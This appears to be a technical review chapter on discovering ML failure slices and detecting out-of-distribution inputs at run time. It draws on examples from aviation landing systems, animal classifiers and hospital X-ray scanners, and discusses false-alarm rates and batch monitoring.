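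*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models get them wrong. From the results of 18 language models on 1,253 hard tasks, it produced 25 clusters, 86.7% of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. To check that this structure wasn't due to chance, the researchers repeated the clustering on 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. They measured how well separated the clusters were on a scale from −1 to 1. The real data scored 0.14, while the shuffled versions averaged −0.085 and none reached 0.14. The failures clearly aren't random, but a score of 0.14 means that the clusters overlap considerably. The test also covers only the clustering as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular cluster is a weakness that would recur on new tasks.

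Other systems write new questions instead of sorting old ones. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for questions that a model gets wrong and then clusters the failures. Models with higher error rates tended to have more clusters (correlation 0.864). *ProbeLLM* interprets this as a sign that those models fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but clustering algorithms often find more clusters when they have more failures to divide, so comparing the same number of failures from each model would be useful.

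People can confirm a slice without labelling the whole dataset. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a slice might consist of comments about one demographic group. Their algorithm picks the errors it is least certain about, and an annotator judges whether they belong to the same slice. On several slices, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available slice-membership labels.

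*GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the usual order by starting with hypotheses about where a model that locates objects in images might fail. A language model proposes the situations, a vision-language model finds objects that match, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common there. Stating the hypothesis before the test makes it harder to choose a slice to fit errors already observed, but someone who tests many proposals still needs fresh data or a correction for multiple testing.

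### Why did the model fail there?

A confirmed slice shows where a model fails, but the failure can have several causes. The table lists some possible reasons for the 60% accuracy on night pictures.

| Cause | What an investigator would find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse training data | very few night pictures in the training set | more night pictures |
| Wrong training labels | many night pictures, but a large share of the dogs labelled "cat" | correcting the labels and retraining |
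| A misleading cue | training dogs mostly on green grass, which looks grey at night | dogs on other backgrounds |
| Wrong test labels | predictions that are right when people check them again | correcting the test set |
| Too little information | pictures so dark that people can't agree on the animal | a better camera, or abstaining |

Different causes of failure could produce the same cluster in the same part of the feature space. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices with three different causes, and Plumb and colleagues created all of theirs with wrong training labels, but both teams used the same kinds of search to find them. An investigator who assumes that every slice needs more data could spend months photographing dogs at night when the problem is that the labels are wrong.

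A developer can check some causes quickly. If a search by description can find night pictures, the developer can use it to count those in the training set, and two or three people can relabel the 50 test pictures in an afternoon. Determining whether the problem is a shortage of data or a poor model family requires the retraining experiments described earlier. After any repair, the developer should retest the other known slices, because Plumb and colleagues cite evidence that fixing one weakness often makes others worse.

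## What should a deployed system check while it runs?

A developer who finds a failure slice before deployment can spend weeks working out its cause, but a running system has to act on each input as it arrives, usually without access to the correct answer. Suppose an animal shelter points a camera at its gate and uses the cat-and-dog classifier to record what comes in. Each kind of problem needs a different fix.

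| What the camera meets | What to do with the prediction | What to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | withhold it | wait for the fog to clear |
| A smear on the lens | withhold it | clean the lens |
| A breed that the training set barely covers | have a person check it | collect pictures of the breed and retrain |
| Ordinary dogs that the model often calls cats | have a person check it | retrain or replace the model |
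| Foxes | withhold it | add a class for foxes |

A single OOD score helps with the middle column at best, because it rarely shows what caused the alarm. The pictures of ordinary dogs may not trigger an alarm at all. The wrong repair can also hide the fault. For example, after retraining on smeared pictures, the classifier may handle them so well that nobody notices the lens is dirty.

Even withholding a prediction takes planning, because something else has to happen instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list human intervention, a safe fallback and updates to the data or model as possible responses to an alarm, and point out that the whole system must be designed to support them. A shelter can leave a gap in its records, but an aircraft close to the ground needs a pilot who is ready to take over.

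### The conditions a system is approved for

Engineers in safety-critical fields start from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Any claim about the system's safety applies only within those conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) relies heavily on the ODD in its machine learning guidance and expects developers to use it to choose training data and to monitor inputs in service.

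For a camera that guides a landing, the ODD might require a clear sky, an altitude between 300 and 3,000 feet, and a time at least 20 minutes from dusk or dawn. Valentin (2022) gives these examples in a master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, but doubts whether such a list can ever be sufficient, because someone can always add another condition. Even a precise list guarantees little about accuracy, because no finite training set covers every picture that satisfies it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, also calls defining the ODD a key remaining challenge and says EASA gives only limited guidance on turning operational assumptions into requirements for a network.

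Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show which problems checking the ODD can and can't reveal. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from so few training images. A third sign may also lie inside the ODD, but the model may not have learned it because of how the developers set up training. The review counts all three as OOD in some sense. By the definitions used so far, the third sign could be familiar data that the model handles badly, and checking the ODD wouldn't reveal the problem.

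### Four checks on a picture of a runway

A landing system could run four checks on each picture, and each of them can pass while the prediction is wrong.

| Check | What it might examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input within the ODD? | altitude, time of day and visibility, from other instruments | a smear on the lens in clear weather |
| Is the input like the training data? | the distance of its features from those of training pictures | a familiar kind of runway that the network handles badly |
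| Is the output plausible? | whether the predicted corners could belong to a real runway | a plausible runway in the wrong place |
| Does the internal representation contain the features the task relies on? | whether the network found runway edges and markings | edges that it found but located inaccurately |

EASA's guidance supports the first three fairly directly. One objective is that the system can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. Others are that it monitors whether its outputs stay within their performance limits and whether its confidence stays at the specified level, and that it records the results. None of these objectives specifies a method or an error rate. Hodge and colleagues want developers to put numbers in their requirements, such as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, because nobody can test a requirement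 for "a robust OOD detector".

EASA describes this guidance as neither definitive nor detailed, and has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

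The internal check has less direct support. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) bases this check on EASA's objectives for a system's "situation representation". But EASA introduces that term when discussing how people and AI systems work together, so applying it to a network's activations seems to be partly the researchers' interpretation.

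### Looking for a runway inside the network

Valentin and colleagues trained a vision transformer to locate the four corners of a runway. The network divides a picture into 256 patches and computes a vector of 384 numbers for each. For every corner, it gives each patch a weight and predicts the corner's position as the weighted average of the patch centres.

To find out what the vectors represent, the researchers used *dictionary learning*. An algorithm looks for a set of directions, called *atoms*, such that a few of them added together approximate any patch vector:

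$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_{512}\, d_{512}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of one patch, the $d_j$ are the atoms, and at most eight of the coefficients $x_j$ can be nonzero. With this limit, the atoms still accounted for more than 90% of the variance in a sample of patch vectors.

The researchers then separated atoms that respond to *content*, such as runway edges, from those that respond to *style*, such as the colours of one satellite service. Their pictures came from four sources, which all show runways but look different. For each atom, they measured the percentage of patches from each source in which it was active, then divided the standard deviation of the four percentages by their mean. They counted the half of the atoms with the lower values as content. An atom active in 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of the patches from the four sources has a value of 0.14 and probably responds to something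 they share, while one active in 20% of the patches from one source and none from the others has a value of 1.73 and probably responds to that source's appearance.

Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total weight in the network's predictions, by the researchers' measure. A second network, trained without pretraining, scored 80%, but its median error on test pictures was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. The measure therefore couldn't explain why the first network was much more accurate.

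The run-time check uses a list of the atoms that are active in a summary of the whole picture. Let $a_j$ be 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 if it isn't. The estimated probability that the necessary features are present is

$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Because $b$ can't be positive and the weights $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the default is to reject the picture, and each active atom can only count towards accepting it. Suppose $b = -3$ and the weights are 2 for a runway edge, 1.5 for threshold markings and 1 for the horizon. A picture with all three gets a probability of 0.82, and one with only the horizon gets 0.12.

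To fit the weights, the researchers needed pictures that should fail, so they cropped the original images to leave all four runway corners outside the frame. A penalty set most weights to zero, so the check used 34 of the 512 atoms. It separated the two kinds of crop with an AUROC of 0.96. About 78% of the selected atoms were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

This result shows that the check can tell whether a runway is in view, which is much easier than predicting whether the network will locate it accurately. Half of the test pictures had an average corner error above 1.9 pixels. Valentin and colleagues call that median typically acceptable, but they also say that errors above two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Pictures with such errors still show a runway, so the check may well accept them. The researchers call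 rejected inputs "out of model scope", a term Guérin and colleagues used for inputs the model gets wrong. Valentin and colleagues didn't test whether the check catches the network's actual errors, and they didn't compare it with a Mahalanobis score or any other detector.

The split between content and style could also be wrong. If all four sources showed only clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would count as content. The researchers also fitted the atoms to patches from the same test pictures they used to evaluate the check, so a test on new airports would be more convincing.

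The check does have one practical advantage over a distance score because it shows which expected features are missing. If the horizon is present but the threshold markings aren't, an engineer can start by investigating the markings.

Some errors could pass all four checks. About 64% of the pictures came from airports with parallel runways, and the researchers painted a coloured mark in the corner of these pictures to tell the network which runway to find. If the pilot had chosen the right-hand runway and the network located the left-hand one, the conditions would still be approved, the picture familiar, the shape plausible and the runway features present. Catching that mistake requires independent information about the aircraft's position.

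### Certifying by performance

Valentin's earlier thesis instead defines OOD by how well models perform. In its example, no training picture contained an eagle, so a runway picture with an eagle in one corner could not have come from the training distribution. But the eagle shouldn't affect the prediction, so an alarm would be of little use. Valentin therefore imagines training many models with the same general method but different random seeds, settings or samples of the data. An input is in-distribution if it has a correct answer, the models' uncertainty estimates for it are very likely to be accurate, and the models' predictions are close together.

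Like Guérin and colleagues' model scope, this definition depends on performance, but it describes a training method rather than one trained network. An input therefore doesn't count as familiar just because one network happens to get it right. The definition also excludes a picture of a cat, because the picture contains no runway corners to find.

Only the agreement between models is easy to measure while the system runs, and Valentin acknowledges that models can agree and still be wrong, as the straight lines fitted to $y = x^2$ were at $x = 2$. The thesis suggests building the ensemble from models with quite different structures. In an ensemble that included both lines and parabolas, the lines would predict 1.83 at that point and the parabolas 4, and the disagreement would raise an alarm. But models with different structures can still make the same mistake if they learn it from the same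 data.

Developers can check in advance whether the stated uncertainties are accurate, but only for groups of inputs. In Valentin's simulations, a test with a 10% margin of error needed about 10,000 examples per group to keep the chance of rejecting a perfectly calibrated model below 1%. Few developers will have that many labelled examples for a group as specific as approaches at dusk to a runway with worn markings.

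The thesis also says that developers must build the detector without labelled OOD examples, because it might otherwise learn to recognise only those examples. The later landing check doesn't meet this requirement, because the researchers fitted it to image crops without a runway. It might therefore miss other cases where the features are inadequate, such as when snow covers half of the markings.

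### When a hospital changes its scanner

Hospitals often change their equipment without changing the diagnostic task. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) list seven possible sources of shift, including image quality, scanning protocol, view direction and patient group. They also note that high uncertainty can come from a hard but familiar image, a deficient model or an OOD image, so the hospital can't tell from it whether to call the scanner's manufacturer or the model's developer.

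A detector's alarm rate can change without a matching change in the classifier's error rate, and vice versa. In an invented example, a classifier that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays is 94% accurate before any change, and the detector flags 5% of images.

| Change | Images flagged | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New software increases the contrast | 70% | 93% |
| Staff take more X-rays from the front of the patient instead of the back | 8% | 76% |

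The new software sets off alarms on most images, but the classifier still works. The change of view sets off few alarms because the images still look like ordinary chest X-rays, but the classifier may then report healthy hearts as enlarged. When the X-rays enter from the front, the heart is farther from the detector plate and so looks larger. Similarly, the Invisible Gorilla study found that out-of-distribution detectors tended to miss some ink colours that made a skin classifier less accurate.

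A hospital usually knows when it has changed its software or protocol, so it can have a radiologist label a sample straight away. If the radiologist labels 200 images after each change, the measured accuracy would typically be within about 4 points of the true accuracy for the new software and within about 6 for the new view. That is precise enough to tell the harmless change from the harmful one. A hospital relying on the alarm rates would have got them the wrong way round.

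### Most alarms are false when unfamiliar inputs are rare

When 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that catches 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest will be right about 15% of the time when it raises an alarm. That is not much better than the one in nine (about 11%) calculated earlier for a detector that catches 60%. The table shows how this percentage changes with the rarity of OOD inputs.

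| Share of inputs that are OOD | Correct alarms per 10,000 inputs | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Catching more OOD inputs would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. With 1% OOD inputs and a 5% false alarm rate, only 17% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every OOD input. For half its alarms to be correct while it catches 90% of OOD inputs, its false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%, and a stricter threshold would normally miss more OOD inputs. An operator therefore can't work out how often an alarm will be correct from a requirement that gives only the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The requirement should also state how common the developer expects OOD inputs to be.

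Running several checks raises the total false alarm rate. If four checks each raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs, independently of one another, at least one of them will flag 18.5% of those inputs. To keep the total at 5%, each check can flag only about 1.3%. Requiring two checks to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss inputs that only one of them can detect, and checks that use the same image or features may make the same mistakes.

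How much harm a false alarm does depends on the system. If a landing system checks ten pictures a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average, and a pilot would soon ignore the warnings. The system can wait for several alarms in a row before alerting the pilot, but successive pictures from an approach are very similar, so a runway that causes one false alarm will often cause a series of them.

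### Watching a batch instead of a single input

Some shifts are too small to detect in any one input, which is a reason to monitor the distribution of inputs as well as their range, as EASA asks. For example, a single approach at 400 feet is within a range of 300 to 3,000 feet, but if nearly all the pictures in a month come from that height, they differ from a training set spread evenly over the range. EASA also wants recordings that can reveal long-term trends, such as drift away from the original assumptions about the ODD.

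Batches can reveal a shift because random variation averages out. Suppose a familiarity score has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, and an ageing scanner lowers the score of every image by $\delta$. The average of $N$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$. If an alarm sounds when the average is three of those standard deviations too low, detecting the shift with 90% probability takes

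$$N \approx \left(\frac{3 + 1.28}{\delta}\right)^2$$

images. The table shows what this means for a hospital that takes 100 images a day.

| Fall in every score | AUROC for a single image | Images needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 19 | 5 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 74 | 18 hours |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 459 | 4.6 days |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1,833 | 18 days |

With a fall of 0.2, the detector is barely better than guessing on a single image, but a batch of 459 is usually enough to detect the change. Only about one ordinary batch in 740 would set off a false alarm, or roughly one every nine years at this hospital, while a detector that flags 5% of single images would raise five false alarms a day. The change of X-ray view would also be easy to notice in a batch of 1,000 images, because it would produce about 80 alarms instead of the usual 50, more than four standard deviations above normal.

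Testing images in groups delays the alarm. By the time it sounds, the hospital may have used the classifier's predictions for several hundred patients, and someone has to decide which cases to review. If the hospital checks separate batches, a shift that begins halfway through one may go unnoticed until the next is complete, because the earlier images dilute it. A sliding window, which drops the oldest image whenever a new one arrives, avoids waiting for the end of a batch, but it tests the data far more often and so needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

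Hodge and colleagues describe a method for sequences of data that makes predictions on several sliding windows and combines the results with Fisher's method. Suppose five windows each look slightly unusual, with a 10% chance of a result at least that extreme on ordinary data. Fisher's method gives a combined probability of about 1.1%. But the formula assumes that the windows are independent, so if they share most of their data, using it without a correction would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

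Averages are also poor at revealing rare inputs, even very strange ones. Hong and colleagues mention children's chest X-rays as OOD for a model trained on adults. If one image in a hundred is of a child and scores three standard deviations below the usual average, the overall average falls by only 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 20,000 images, or 200 days at this hospital. Reviewing the lowest-scoring images individually works much better. If scores follow a bell curve, about half of each week's ten lowest-scoring images would be of children, and a radiologist who reviewed those ten would see the problem in the first week.
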